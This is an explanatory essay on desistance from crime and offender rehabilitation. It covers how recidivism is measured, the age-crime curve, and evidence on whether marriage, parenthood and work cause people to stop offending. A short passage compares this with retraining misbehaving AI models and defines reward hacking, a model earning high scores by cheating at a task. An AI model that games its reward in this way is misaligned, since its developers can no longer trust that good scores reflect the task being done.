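# Desistance from Crime, the Evidence on Offender Rehabilitation, and the Comparison with Retraining AI Systems

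## What desistance and rehabilitation mean and how they are measured

Desistance from crime is the process by which people who have offended stop and do not start again. Rehabilitation is, roughly, what prisons, probation services and courts do to support that process, though writers on punishment use the word in several ways. Most criminology is about why people commit crimes, and the study of why they stop became a field of its own only towards the end of the twentieth century. Rocque (2021), in *But What Does It Mean?*, recalls that a journal editor told two of the field's pioneers, John Laub and Robert Sampson, that desistance was not a word.

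Most people who start offending eventually stop, as McNeill, Farrall and colleagues point out in *How and why people stop offending*, and many do so without help from any programme. This makes it harder to show that a programme works, because a prison's count of its successes will include people who would have stopped anyway.

### What counts as desisting

Early researchers defined desistance as a crime-free gap, which is the easiest thing to observe. One study of people imprisoned for robbery required five years without an arrest. Others in Rocque's survey of the literature required one year, three years or more than ten, so the same record could count as desistance in one study but not in another. Many people also offend in bursts separated by quiet periods, and a researcher who looks during a quiet period will find what in the 1980s Alfred Blumstein and his co-authors called "false desistance".

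Laub and Sampson distinguished termination, the point at which a person stops offending, from desistance, the process that leads to termination and supports it. Termination is dated by the last offence, but nobody can be sure which offence is the last while the person is alive. Weaver's *Understanding Desistance*, a review of theories in the field, discusses this difficulty.

Desistance also differs from an absence of recidivism. Recidivism is a recorded return to crime after a sanction, so it depends on what police and courts do as well as on what the person does. Someone who shoplifted for ten years without being caught and then stopped has desisted, but could never have been a recidivist because no court had sanctioned him. The US National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) gives a contrasting example of a convicted armed robber whom police later arrest for shoplifting. Under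 the usual measures, this person is a recidivist, although the drop in seriousness may be a sign that desistance is under way.

Rocque would define desistance as a decline in criminality, meaning a person's underlying risk of antisocial conduct, so someone could be desisting while still committing some crimes. This has some merit, because conduct over a year or two is a noisy measure of disposition. But it also makes it true by definition that people desist when their dispositions change, when evidence should settle whether changed motives are what reduces offending. Defining desistance by conduct over time leaves that question open.

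Shadd Maruna and Stephen Farrall proposed in 2004 that desistance has levels. Primary desistance is any crime-free gap. Secondary desistance is a change of identity, in which the person stops seeing himself as an offender. Fergus McNeill later added tertiary desistance, which McNeill and Schinkel (2026), in *Belonging, Desistance and Corrections*, describe as acceptance and belonging in a community. It covers both how other people see the person and how he sees his own place in society. The numbering is misleading because the levels can occur in a different order. Acceptance by a new group may come first, followed by a new self-image and then a change in conduct. Some writers therefore prefer the names act, identity and relational desistance.

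A man who has gone five years without an arrest but still thinks of himself as a thief has no recorded recidivism over those years. He has achieved primary desistance if he really has stolen nothing in that time, which an arrest record cannot establish. Because he still sees himself as a thief, he has not achieved secondary desistance, however well he behaves. Tertiary desistance depends on whether other people recognise that he has changed. His employer may trust him with the till and his neighbours may think him honest, even though he does not see himself that way. But if he hides his past and avoids company, as some of the ten women did in a Swedish study that McNeill and Schinkel summarise, nobody is in a position to recognise the change.

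It is not known whether he has stopped stealing for good. His opinion of himself is fairly weak evidence that he might steal again, since a man can also call himself a thief as a warning to himself. Theories that treat a new identity as the cause of lasting change imply that he is at greater risk than a man with the same record who no longer thinks of himself as a thief, but this is a prediction to be tested, not part of the definition of desistance.

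### What counts as rehabilitation

Desistance is something a person does, while rehabilitation is something an institution does to or with that person. The philosophers Forsberg and Douglas (2020), in *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?*, sort the meanings of the word by aim and arrive at five:

- Anti-recidivism: the aim is to make reoffending less likely.
- Harm reduction: the aim is to prevent harmful conduct by the offender, within the range of harms that are the criminal law's business.
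- Therapy: the aim is to cure or ease a mental deficit that the people intervening believe contributed to the crime or will lead to another.
- Moral improvement: the aim is to make the offender a better person, which different writers take to mean better beliefs, character, motives or actions.
- Restoration: the aim is to repair the offender's moral or social standing and relationships, or to build the capacities, including vocational ones, that such repair requires.

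Changing someone's motives fits most naturally under moral improvement, though it may equally be a means of reducing crime. Removing obstacles, for instance by finding a released prisoner somewhere to live, counts as anti-recidivism if the aim is to cut reoffending and as restoration if the aim is to return him to ordinary social life. In an older usage, which Forsberg and Douglas note but do not adopt, "reform" means the change of character and "rehabilitation" means only improving skills, capacities and opportunities.

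All five definitions classify an intervention by its aim, so a programme that fails, or makes people worse, still counts as rehabilitation. The same programme can also succeed by one definition and fail by another. A course that teaches a burglar to avoid tempting situations may stop his burgling without changing his opinion of burglary, in which case it succeeds as anti-recidivism but fails as moral improvement. The UK Ministry of Justice and most research on programmes use recidivism as the outcome measure, so most of the evidence bears on the first definition and only indirectly on the fourth.

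Forsberg and Douglas exclude confinement and deterrence from their definition of rehabilitation. Confinement prevents crime by making it physically impossible, and deterrence by threatening punishment. Either can lower recidivism in someone who still wants to offend and would do so if the confinement or threat ended. In practice, a prison sentence can combine both with rehabilitation. A man cannot burgle houses while he is inside, he may dread going back, and he may have attended a course. If he then stays out of trouble, no one can tell from his record alone which of these was responsible.

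Some writers care as much about how offenders are reformed as about whether they are. Jean Hampton, who defended punishment as moral education, wanted the wrongdoer to reject the crime because it is wrong. She contrasted this with an animal conditioned by an electric fence to stay in its pasture. On her view, a drug or conditioning regime that produced flawless conduct would not achieve this moral aim. Others would accept methods that bypass the offender's reasoning if they are safe and effective.

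### How recidivism is counted

The US National Institute of Justice measures recidivism by counting arrests, convictions or imprisonment, typically within three years of release. The recidivism rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. The National Academies report federal figures on people who left prison in 34 states in 2012. Within five years, police had arrested 70.8% of them for a new crime, courts had convicted 54.4%, and 45.8% had gone back to prison.

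Arrest figures include people who committed no crime, and conviction figures omit people whose crimes prosecutors could not prove. Reimprisonment figures include people returned for technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions such as a failed drug test or a missed appointment. Many recorded technical violations involve new crimes. In a study of more than 265,000 technical violations in California in 2003–04, only 35% were non-criminal. Counting these violations can still change a study's result. One study cited by the National Academies found that imprisonment affected later reimprisonment but not later reconviction, and attributed the difference to technical violations.

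Measured rates of return to prison also depend on the sample, because people who cycle in and out of prison are over-represented among those released in any given year. In data from 17 states, about half of the people in release-year samples never returned to prison, compared with roughly two-thirds of everyone who had been in prison over the period.

England and Wales use a narrower measure. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) defines a proven reoffence as an offence committed within one year of release from custody, a non-custodial conviction or a caution, which leads to a conviction or caution within that year or the following six months. The data come from a police database, so crimes that other bodies prosecute, such as benefit fraud, may be poorly represented.

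Undetected crime is the largest omission. Police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while a household survey of victims estimated 9.6 million. The two sources cover slightly different offences, and the gap between them does not include recorded crimes that nobody solves. A 2003 survey estimated that 3.8 million people had committed an offence in the previous year, but the official reoffending cohort for 2005–06 contained only about 629,000.

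Recorded rates also change with policing and the courts. If two people commit the same offence, the one who lives where there are more police is more likely to be recorded as a recidivist. Court delays can lower the rate, because a conviction does not count if it comes after the measurement period ends. The measured reoffending rate in England and Wales fell when courts slowed down during the pandemic and rose again as they caught up. The latest figure, in the *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026), is 29.9%, and the Ministry of Justice says it cannot separate the effect of the courts' recovery from that of several recent changes in release and probation policy.

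Measured reoffending also depends on the length of follow-up. The Ministry's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* tracked the people who entered the reoffending figures in 2016–17. After three months 14.0% had reoffended, after a year 29.4%, and after seven years 53.2%. A programme that only delayed reoffending would look successful after one year but might show no effect after seven. Rocque suggests that a follow-up of less than nine or ten years may be too short to capture the whole process of desistance, and very few programme evaluations run that long.

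A yes-or-no measure also misses changes in how often people reoffend. In the same cohort, 12% of the reoffenders committed 47% of the reoffences. If they had halved their offending, total reoffences would have fallen by nearly a quarter, but the reoffending rate would not have changed.

### Telling a programme's effect from everything else

In the latest *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin*, adults leaving prison in England and Wales had a reoffending rate of 68.2% after sentences of under twelve months and 22.9% after longer ones. Courts give short and long sentences to different sorts of offender, so we can't conclude from these rates that long sentences reform people. A selection effect is a difference between groups that existed before the event or programme credited with it. Selection effects are common in programmes because prisoners who volunteer for a course may already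 want to change, staff may pick cooperative prisoners, and those who finish differ from those who drop out.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and past convictions, but they rarely have data on motivation. A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning people at random to the programme or a comparison group, so that, apart from the programme, the groups differ only by chance. Researchers preserve this advantage by comparing everyone assigned to the programme, including dropouts, with everyone assigned to the comparison group. The result still applies most directly to people and prisons like those in the trial.

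Studies often report their results as an odds ratio: the odds of reoffending with treatment divided by the odds without it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio below 1 favours treatment. Suppose that 40% of people reoffend without a programme and that the programme has an odds ratio of 0.75:

- The odds without treatment are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667.
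- The odds with treatment are 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.5.
- The reoffending rate with treatment is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 33.3%.

In this example, an odds ratio of 0.75 means about a sixth fewer reoffenders, not a quarter fewer, or one fewer for every fifteen people treated. The absolute reduction also depends on the base rate. If 10% would otherwise reoffend, the same ratio lowers the rate to 7.7%, a drop of little more than two percentage points.

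Any such estimate is uncertain because of chance, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Researchers construct a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In a hypothetical trial with 300 people in each group, 120 of the untreated and 100 of the treated reoffend. The odds ratio is 0.75, and the interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.05. That range includes both a large benefit and no benefit, which is an odds ratio of 1. With 1,200 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 0.89, which excludes 1. Many criminal justice trials are closer to the first size, or smaller.

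The usual remedy is meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It cannot correct flaws in those studies, though, and it is vulnerable to small-study effects, the tendency of small studies to report larger benefits than large ones. One common cause is that small studies with null results go unpublished. With 60 people in each group and a 40% base rate, a trial will reach conventional statistical significance only if it finds an odds ratio of about 0.45 or lower, equivalent to cutting reoffending from 40% to 23%. If the only small trials published are those that reach significance, the published average will exaggerate the benefit even if every trial was conducted honestly. Small programmes may also be more effective, for example because the people who designed them supervise them more closely, and the pattern alone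 does not distinguish the two explanations.

### The same question about AI models

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also try to correct systems that have misbehaved, and must then judge from a system's conduct whether its disposition has changed or only the behaviour they tested. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts using data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking is earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Misalignment is a model's disposition to act against what its developers or users intend.

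## Growing out of crime with age

To judge a rehabilitation programme, evaluators have to know how much participants would have improved just by getting older. Criminologists start from the age-crime curve, a graph of recorded offending at each age. In its textbook form, the curve rises steeply through the early teens, peaks at about 17 and drops quickly in early adulthood. Moffitt (1993), in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, gives the usual figures: the number of active offenders falls by more than half by the early twenties, and almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped by 28.

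Canadian police figures have roughly this shape, with a gentler slope. Allen's *Young adult offenders in Canada, 2014*, a report for the national statistics office, gives the number of people police accused of a crime that year per 100,000 people in each age group: 4,322 at 12–17, 5,428 at 18–24, 4,712 at 25–29 and 4,022 at 30–34. The rate in the early thirties was only about a quarter below the peak. These rates include people who first got into trouble as adults, so they do not show what share of teenage offenders have stopped.

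The peak age of arrest in the United States had moved to 32 by 2024, according to *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve* (2025), an analysis of FBI data. Arrests for murder, robbery, rape and car theft still peak near their historical ages, but those for aggravated assault, burglary and ordinary theft do not. Much of this shift comes from a steep fall in arrests of young people. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), the juvenile arrest rate was 16,700 per 100,000 in 1996, higher than the adult rate in any year since 1980. By 2024 the juvenile rate was 2,891, compared with 5,301 for adults. The fall reflects changes in policing as well as in conduct.

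### What the curve does not reveal about one person

The number of crimes a population commits is the number of offenders multiplied by the average number each commits, so a fall in either can produce the same decline with age. Suppose 200 of a town's 17-year-olds each commit five crimes a year, 1,000 in total. Ten years later, the same 200 people commit 250 a year. Perhaps 150 of them have desisted and the other 50 still commit five crimes each, or perhaps all 200 still offend, at an average of 1.25 crimes a year, and nobody has desisted.

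Crime probably peaks in the teenage years because more people offend. Moffitt cites an English study by David Farrington, which found that the number of offenders rises in adolescence but each offender's rate does not, and American researchers have replicated this finding. It suggests that the later fall consists largely of people stopping, but it doesn't show whether they stop abruptly or gradually. If everyone stopped abruptly, each at a different age, the population's crime rate would fall just as smoothly as if everyone had tapered off.

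A curve drawn from a single year also compares different people. The 18-year-olds of 2024 were born in 2006 and the 36-year-olds in 1988. Suppose police arrested 100 of every 1,000 people in the older group at 18 and 40 of every 1,000 at 36, but only 30 of every 1,000 in the younger group at 18. In 2024 the 36-year-olds would have the higher arrest rate, even though their own rate had fallen by 60% since they were 18.

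Something like this has happened in the United States. *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve* attributes the later peak for burglary and theft to differences in overall offending between birth cohorts (people born in the same period), though the evidence on aggravated assault is more ambiguous. Within recent cohorts, offending still falls after the teenage years for most offences. An earlier analysis of male arrests, *The End of the Age-Crime Curve*, similarly found that the arrest rate in 2019 peaked at age 27 instead of around 18, but that the old curve remained when the data were split by year of birth.

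Crime has fallen most among the young elsewhere too. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) found that the state's arrest rate for violent felonies at ages 18–22 fell from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019, while the rate for people in their late thirties and older rose. Payne and Piquero, in *Developmental Criminology and the Crime Decline*, describe a similar drop in convictions among young people in Scotland between 1989 and 2011.

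### Whether age itself reduces crime

In *Age and the Explanation of Crime* (1983), Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson argued that the age distribution of crime is much the same across a broad range of social conditions. If so, social causes cannot easily explain it. The age at which people marry differs between societies, and the supply of jobs changes from decade to decade, so if marriage or work caused crime to decline with age, the timing of the decline should vary too. Hirschi and Gottfredson concluded that age affects crime directly. They also doubted that criminologists needed to follow the same people for decades, because they thought such studies would have little to explain about ageing.

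Three years later, Hirschi and Gottfredson (1986), in *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality*, separated criminal acts from criminality, the tendency to commit them. They thought it likely that criminality stays the same through life while the acts become less frequent for biological reasons. Rocque defines desistance as a decline in criminality. If Hirschi and Gottfredson are right, hardly anyone desists by that definition, even though nearly everyone stops offending.

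The claim that the curve is the same everywhere is too strong. Allen found that in Canada's northern territories, the rate of people accused of crime in 2014 peaked at age 24 and stayed high until about 50, mainly because of mischief and disturbing the peace. Recent American figures don't fit a fixed curve either. The weaker claim that most cohorts offend less as they move through adulthood has held up much better, and even that makes programmes harder to evaluate.

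The fall in offending with age does not prove that age is the cause. Brown and Males argued in 2011 that teenagers offend more because they are poorer. Shulman, Steinberg and Piquero tested this explanation in *The age-crime curve in adolescence and early adulthood* and rejected it.

Sweeten, Piquero and Steinberg (2013) ran a broader test in *Age and the Explanation of Crime, Revisited*. They used data from a study that followed more than 1,300 serious young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia for seven years, from an average age of 16.5. They asked how much of the fall in crime between ages 15 and 25 would remain if 40 other things that changed over those years had stayed constant. The table combines shares from their paper with details from Sweeten in Arizona State University's *Age and the decline in crime*.

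| Theory | Examples of what the researchers measured | Share of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Antisocial friends, peer pressure, gangs | 49% |
| Strain | Homelessness, moving, being a victim of crime | 40% |
| Social control | Relationships, children, school, probation | 26% |
| Psychosocial maturity | Impulse control, self-regulation, moral disengagement | 24% |
| Procedural justice | Whether the legal system seems fair | 3% |
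| All measures together | The above, plus the costs and rewards of crime | 69% |

The separate shares add up to far more than 69% because the changes overlap. A young man who leaves a gang probably has fewer delinquent friends and is less likely to be attacked, so the same drop in his offending counts toward the shares for both learning theory and strain theory.

"Explained" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that offending fell as these measures changed. The causation could run the other way, since someone who has decided to stop stealing may then drop the friends he used to steal with. The 24% for psychosocial maturity is also not the share explained by changed motives, because that measure combines self-control with moral disengagement, the habit of excusing harm to other people.

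Sweeten had expected the 40 measures to account for the whole effect of age and was surprised that they left 31% unexplained. That remainder could be the direct effect of age that Hirschi and Gottfredson proposed, or it could reflect things that the interviews measured badly or missed. But their theory requires the fall in crime with age to be inexplicable, and social and psychological changes predict more than two-thirds of it.

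### Whether some offenders never grow out of it

Hirschi and Gottfredson expected everyone to commit less crime with age. Moffitt proposed that the age-crime curve combines two groups. Adolescence-limited offenders, the larger group, start in their teens and soon stop. Life-course-persistent offenders, a small and mostly male group, behave antisocially from early childhood onwards. Moffitt attributed their behavior to childhood neuropsychological problems that difficult surroundings make worse over time.

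Terrie Moffitt explained offending that is limited to adolescence by a "maturity gap". Teenagers mature physically years before society treats them as adults, and they copy delinquent peers who seem to have the independence they want. Once they take on adult roles, they have less reason to offend. On this account, most young offenders stop without deep reform because their behaviour was a response to their situation rather than a settled disposition.

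Moffitt's main evidence came from 1,037 New Zealand children born in 1972–73. About 5% of the boys had above-average antisocial ratings at all seven assessments between the ages of 3 and 15, and their parents, their teachers and the boys themselves rated them as very antisocial. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the boys also became delinquent. They had been unremarkable as children, but by 15 they matched the persistent group in the variety and frequency of their offences and in their appearances in juvenile court.

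So nobody could have separated the two groups by their conduct at 15. Moffitt also cites an American attempt to identify future career offenders at first arrest. Predictions based on what officials typically know, such as the offence and the offender's age and attitudes, were no better than chance. Adding self-reports of how serious the delinquency was, along with emotional problems, improved on chance by only 7%. Moffitt proposes looking instead at childhood, where the two groups differ.

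John Laub and Robert Sampson ran the longest test of whether childhood predicts the end of a criminal career. They followed to age 70 a group of delinquent boys whom Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had first studied in Massachusetts reform schools in the 1940s. Nearly all the men eventually stopped offending, although a persistent type, if one exists, should be common in such a group. They stopped at very different ages, and their childhood traits were a poor guide to when. Sampson and Laub (2005) present these results as evidence against Moffitt's two groups. Their own theory, in *Understanding Desistance from Crime*, attributes desistance to informal social control, meaning restraint that comes from ties to family, work and community.

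Moffitt has a partial reply. She wrote in 1993 that a persistent offender's behaviour may change with his opportunities while "the underlying disposition persists throughout the life course". A man might give up burglary at 45 but go on bullying his family, and his arrest record would show only that the burglaries had stopped. Her later review, *Male Antisocial Behaviour in Adolescence and Beyond*, concluded that the theory still held up after 25 years.

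Still, the theory is much weaker as a forecast of crime if its persistent offenders also stop. In 1993 the New Zealand participants were barely out of their teens, and Moffitt acknowledged that the other studies she relied on each covered only two or three points in life. The Glueck follow-up covers most of a lifetime, but its men grew up in one part of America before the Second World War, and a later generation might follow a different pattern. Childhood trouble may well help predict who will offend more, but on this evidence it does not identify people who will never stop.

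### How risk falls with time free of crime

The risk of a new offence falls with age, and also as a person spends longer "clean", meaning without further contact with the justice system. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, studied this second decline and reasoned that at some point the risk must be no higher than that of a peer whom police have never arrested. They called this point "redemption". The practical question was how long an old record should count against someone looking for work, since more than 80% of US employers check for one, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2011). The Institute describes a slightly easier standard, under which the person's risk need only match that of similar people of the same age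 in the general population, some of whom have records themselves.

In the Ministry of Justice's seven-year follow-up, the risk of reoffending fell steeply after the first year. Within one year, 29.4% of offenders had a proven reoffence, and within seven years 53.2% did. About a third of the 70.6% with no proven reoffence in the first year reoffended in the next six years. Their average risk over those six years was between 6% and 7% a year, less than a quarter of the first-year figure.

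Among people who have not yet reoffended, the yearly rate of reoffending can fall even if no one's own risk does, because high-risk people tend to reoffend early and leave the group. Suppose 100 people leave prison, half with a 60% chance of reoffending in any year and half with a 10% chance, and these risks never change. In the first year, 35% reoffend. Those who remain are mostly low-risk, so the rate among them is about 25% in the second year and 18% in the third.

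A person with a long clean record may have changed, or may have been low-risk from the start. An employer does not need to know which, because an applicant with ten clean years is a better prospect than one with ten clean weeks either way. But the record alone does not prove that the person reformed.

### Why a before-and-after comparison flatters a programme

If offenders improve without treatment, a before-and-after comparison will make any programme seem to work. Suppose 100 men aged 20 take a prison course. They committed 400 offences in the year before prison and 280 in the year after release. The course will appear to have cut their offending by 30%, even if they would have improved as much without it.

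Suppose the prison had chosen the 100 prisoners who took the course at random from 200 applicants. The other 100 also committed 400 offences in the year before prison, and without the course they committed 320 in the year after release. The first group committed 120 fewer offences after release, but 80 of those offences would have been avoided without the course. The course therefore prevented 40 offences, or 12.5% of the 320 expected without it. Even if the course had had no effect, the governor could have reported a 20% fall in offences.

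Ageing may not account for all of that 20%. Offending comes in bursts and courts tend to imprison people after a bad stretch, so the year before prison is likely to be worse than their average year. Their offending would then fall somewhat even without ageing.

A comparison can mislead in the same way if it ignores how long people have already gone without offending. In the earlier example of 100 released prisoners, none of whom ever changes, 35% reoffend in the first year and about 25% of the rest reoffend in the second. If a charity accepts only those with a clean first year, and compares their second-year reoffending rate with everyone's first-year rate, it will appear to have cut reoffending by more than a quarter even if it helped no one. A fair comparison group has to match the participants in time since the last offence as well as in age and criminal record.

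## Marriage, parenthood, work and place as causes of desistance

Robert Sampson and John Laub attribute desistance to informal social control, the restraint that comes from a person's ties to others. They call their theory age-graded because the most important ties change with age, from parents and school in childhood to a spouse and an employer in adulthood. They use "turning point" to mean a life event, such as marriage or a job, that turns a person towards or away from crime. On their theory, a delinquent childhood does not determine whether a man commits crime as an adult, because he can form strong ties at 25 that he lacked at 15.

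An offender may also desist without deciding to reform, which Laub and Sampson called "desistance by default". He puts so much time into a marriage or a job that he does not want to risk losing it, and he has stopped offending before he realises it. Skardhamar and Savolainen (2012) describe and test this idea in *Does employment contribute to desistance?* If desistance by default is common, helping people into steady work could reduce crime without first changing what they want. But in *Understanding Desistance from Crime*, Laub and Sampson accepted only that family and work seem to predict desistance, and judged the evidence then available neither strong nor convincing.

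### How a tie could reduce crime

Suppose that a 25-year-old who burgles houses with two friends at weekends gets married. There are several ways in which this might reduce his burgling:

- He has more to lose. A conviction could now cost him his marriage, and the potential loss grows with every year he puts into it.
- His wife supervises him. She asks where he has been and notices cash that he can't explain. An employer does something similar during working hours.
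- His routine changes. He spends his weekends with her family, which leaves less time for burglary.
- He sees less of the two friends.
- He starts to see himself as a husband and provider, a change that identity theories treat as the main cause of desistance.

*Understanding the Marriage Effect* (Lyngstad and Skardhamar, 2013) adds two other ways marriage might help a man stop offending. His wife and in-laws may give him practical help, and the wedding has legal and symbolic significance.

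These mechanisms imply different outcomes if the marriage ends. If his wife's supervision kept him out of trouble, he will probably go back to burglary when she leaves. A new view of himself might outlast the marriage. Pacific Standard's *Marriage May Calm a Criminal Impulse in Men* describes a study in which the conviction rate of men who divorced was 18% higher after the divorce than before it, while the rate among men who stayed married fell by 80%. The restraint therefore seems to depend on the marriage. But it is also harder to stay married to a man who has gone back to crime, so the offending may have caused some of the divorces.

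### Marriage

The best-known estimate of the effect of marriage comes from Sampson, Laub and Wimer's *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006). They used records from age 17 to 32 for 475 of the Boston boys the Gluecks had studied, and followed 52 of them to age 70. They compared each man's married years with his unmarried years, which removes lifelong differences between men, such as a bad childhood, from the comparison.

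It does not remove differences between years in the same man's life. He may be more likely to marry in a year when he has a job and is drinking less, and he would probably commit fewer crimes in that year anyway. To adjust for this, Sampson and colleagues estimated how likely each man was to be married in each year, given what they knew about him, and gave a year more weight the less likely his actual status was. If a man had a 20% chance of being married at 24 and was married, that year counts five times (1 / 0.20). If he had an 80% chance, it counts 1.25 times. After weighting, the married and unmarried years should be similar on everything the researchers measured.

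Scholars Strategy Network's *John H. Laub*, a profile of one of the researchers, reports that being married was associated with an average reduction of about 35% in the odds of crime. A man with a 40% chance of offending in an unmarried year would therefore have about a 30% chance in a married one, which is a large effect if it is real.

Weighting still leaves out motivation, which researchers rarely measure. Suppose a man gets tired of prison at 24 and stops burgling, and this makes a woman more willing to marry him. The analysis could then wrongly attribute the change in his behaviour to the marriage. Bjerk, in *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, calls this dynamic selection. Using an American survey of young people, he showed that the resulting bias could be quite large, and that the kind of weighting Sampson and colleagues used might make it worse.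 A systematic review of 58 studies, also titled *Does marriage reduce crime?*, found that most reported less crime among married people, especially men, but that none had demonstrated that marriage was the cause.

Looking at when offending declines can help show whether marriage caused the decline. Imagine a man who commits 12, 8 and 4 offences in the three years before his wedding, and 4 a year afterwards. His average falls from 8 to 4, so comparing averages makes it look as if marriage halved his offending. But he was already down to 4 offences in the year before he married, and the number has not fallen since.

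Lyngstad and Skardhamar found something close to this pattern in Norwegian government registers, which cover the whole population. They followed all 120,821 men aged 20 to 50 who married for the first time between 1995 and 2001, checking whether each committed a recorded offence in each of up to five years before and after the wedding year. The odds of offending fell by about 40% over the five years before the wedding year. Five years after it, the odds were about 12% higher than in the wedding year. For serious crimes, the odds fell by about 31% and then rose by about 26%.

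The later rise doesn't show that marriage makes men offend more. Lyngstad and Skardhamar suggest that men who are prone to crime tend to marry during an unusually calm period, and some of them gradually move back towards their normal level of offending. Their study also has no comparison group of men who stayed single, so it tracks offending before and after the wedding but doesn't measure how much these men would have offended if they hadn't married.

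American data show much the same decline before the wedding. Massenkoff and Rose (2024), in *Family Formation and Crime*, linked arrest records in Washington State to marriage and birth certificates. Arrests of both men and women fell by about half over the three years before they married, and then levelled off. The data include only couples who had a child together at some point, but they cover roughly a quarter of a million people of each sex, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

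A defender of Sampson and Laub can fairly reply that a couple's bond forms before the wedding. Some of the Glueck men said their turning point came when they met their wives. In Norway couples commonly live together for years before they marry, so if a partner's supervision and company reduce crime, the fall should start well before the wedding. Lyngstad and Skardhamar accept this, and cite a Finnish study in which moving in together was associated with less crime but marriage was not. They also note that an earlier analysis of the Glueck men found no significant fall before the wedding and a decline after it. Those men married mostly in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the wedding changed a couple's daily life far more than it did for the Norwegian couples.

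The timing studies are strong evidence that the wedding itself is no longer much of a turning point, but they don't show whether the relationship is. We would expect offending to decline gradually over several years whether the relationship caused the decline or the man found a partner because he had already started to settle down. Researchers cannot assign partners at random, so this may be hard to settle.

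### Becoming a parent

Pregnancy gives researchers a clearer test than marriage because many pregnancies are unplanned and nearly all have a clear start date. A man usually learns on a particular day that he is going to be a father, whereas a couple can move towards marriage gradually over years.

Massenkoff and Rose studied about 533,000 first-time mothers and 503,000 first-time fathers. To allow for ageing, they compared new parents with people of the same age who would have their first child one to five years later. For example, if arrests of women who conceive at 20 fell from 20 to 10 per 10,000 a month, while arrests of the later mothers fell from 16 to 15 over the same ages, they would attribute a drop of 1 to ageing and the other 9 to pregnancy. The method depends on the two groups ageing out of crime at the same pace, and their arrest rates moved closely together before the pregnancies.

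Massenkoff and Rose found that mothers' arrests fell by nearly 100% during pregnancy, then rebounded and settled about 50% below their earlier level for the three years the study covered. Fathers' arrests fell by about 30% and settled about 20% below their earlier level. Massenkoff and Rose compare the fall among fathers with the effect of California's three-strikes law, under which the threat of almost 20 extra years in prison cut yearly felonies by 15–20%.

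Offending declines before marriage, but neither mothers nor fathers showed a decline in the months before conception. Most of the fall among fathers came six to seven months before the birth, around when many would have learned of the pregnancy. If couples had conceived because they were already settling down, some of the fall should have come earlier. The results for fathers are also more informative, because pregnancy does not physically keep men from offending.

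A second comparison used parents of stillborn children, who had also gone at least 20 weeks into a pregnancy but did not go on to raise that child. Compared with unmarried fathers of stillborn children, unmarried fathers of live-born children became about one percentage point less likely to be arrested in any six-month period, or about 17% of the average rate. This result agrees with the main analysis but is weaker evidence, because it rests on only 1,380 unmarried fathers of stillborn children and grief could have affected their conduct.

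The results apply only to couples who continue a pregnancy. If men whose partners have abortions don't change, the average effect of conceiving is smaller. Massenkoff and Rose calculate that even if half of all prospective parents were missing from their data for this reason, men would still show a lasting fall of more than 10%.

But they also found that domestic violence arrests of fathers rose from fewer than 10 per 10,000 men a month just before pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth. Among unmarried first-time fathers, 8% were arrested for domestic violence within two years. The increase offset about half of the fall in arrests for other offences. Some of it could be a change in reporting, but in a national survey 3.1% of mothers reported physical violence in the first year after a birth, compared with 1.7% during pregnancy. A study of only theft and drug arrests would have missed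 the increase, and a study of total arrests would have understated both the increase and the fall.

Massenkoff and Rose think that becoming a parent changes people's preferences, for example by making them care more about the future, rather than simply taking up their time. Unmarried parents account for nearly all of the lasting decline in arrests, yet only 18% of such couples in the United States still live together five years after the birth, and men with a child living elsewhere spend less than half an hour a day on direct childcare. The lasting decline also came only with the first child. Arrests dipped around the second birth but then rose again.

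This is evidence against the idea that fathers are just too busy to offend. It is weaker evidence on whether they offend less because their preferences have changed or because they fear what they could lose. A father who lives apart from his child can still lose contact with her if he goes to prison, and a second child may add little to the fear the first created. Still, of the family events in these studies, a first pregnancy is the best-supported turning point, at least for property and drug crime.

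### Work

In their original analysis, Sampson and Laub found that stable work at ages 17–25 predicted less crime at ages 25–32 among the Glueck men, even after they allowed for intelligence, childhood traits and earlier arrests. But Skardhamar and Savolainen point out that one of the three items in the job stability index was "work habits", which covered how reliable and hard-working the employer thought the man was. This is partly a measure of his character, so it might predict his crimes whether or not the job had any effect on him.

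Later studies compared each person's periods in and out of work, with mixed results. One American study of repeat offenders found no link between employment and most kinds of crime, but more property crime while people were employed, perhaps because some jobs give them opportunities to steal. A Dutch study of young men released from juvenile institutions found less offending during employment, especially when a firm hired them directly rather than through an agency.

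Skardhamar and Savolainen set out three accounts of how work and crime might be connected, each of which implies a different timing:

| Account | What happens before the job | What happens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point | Offending continues | Offending falls |
| Hook for change | The person has begun to desist | The job helps him go further |
| Settling down | The person has largely stopped | Little or no further change |

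One study examined 1,063 Norwegian men with at least five convictions for serious offences and little recent work, who then got a job that lasted at least six months. Their average age was about 35. For 73% of them, offending was already low well before the job began. About 25% had been offending at a much higher rate but cut down sharply before they started work. Only about 2%, some twenty men, were still offending often when they took the job and then offended substantially less.

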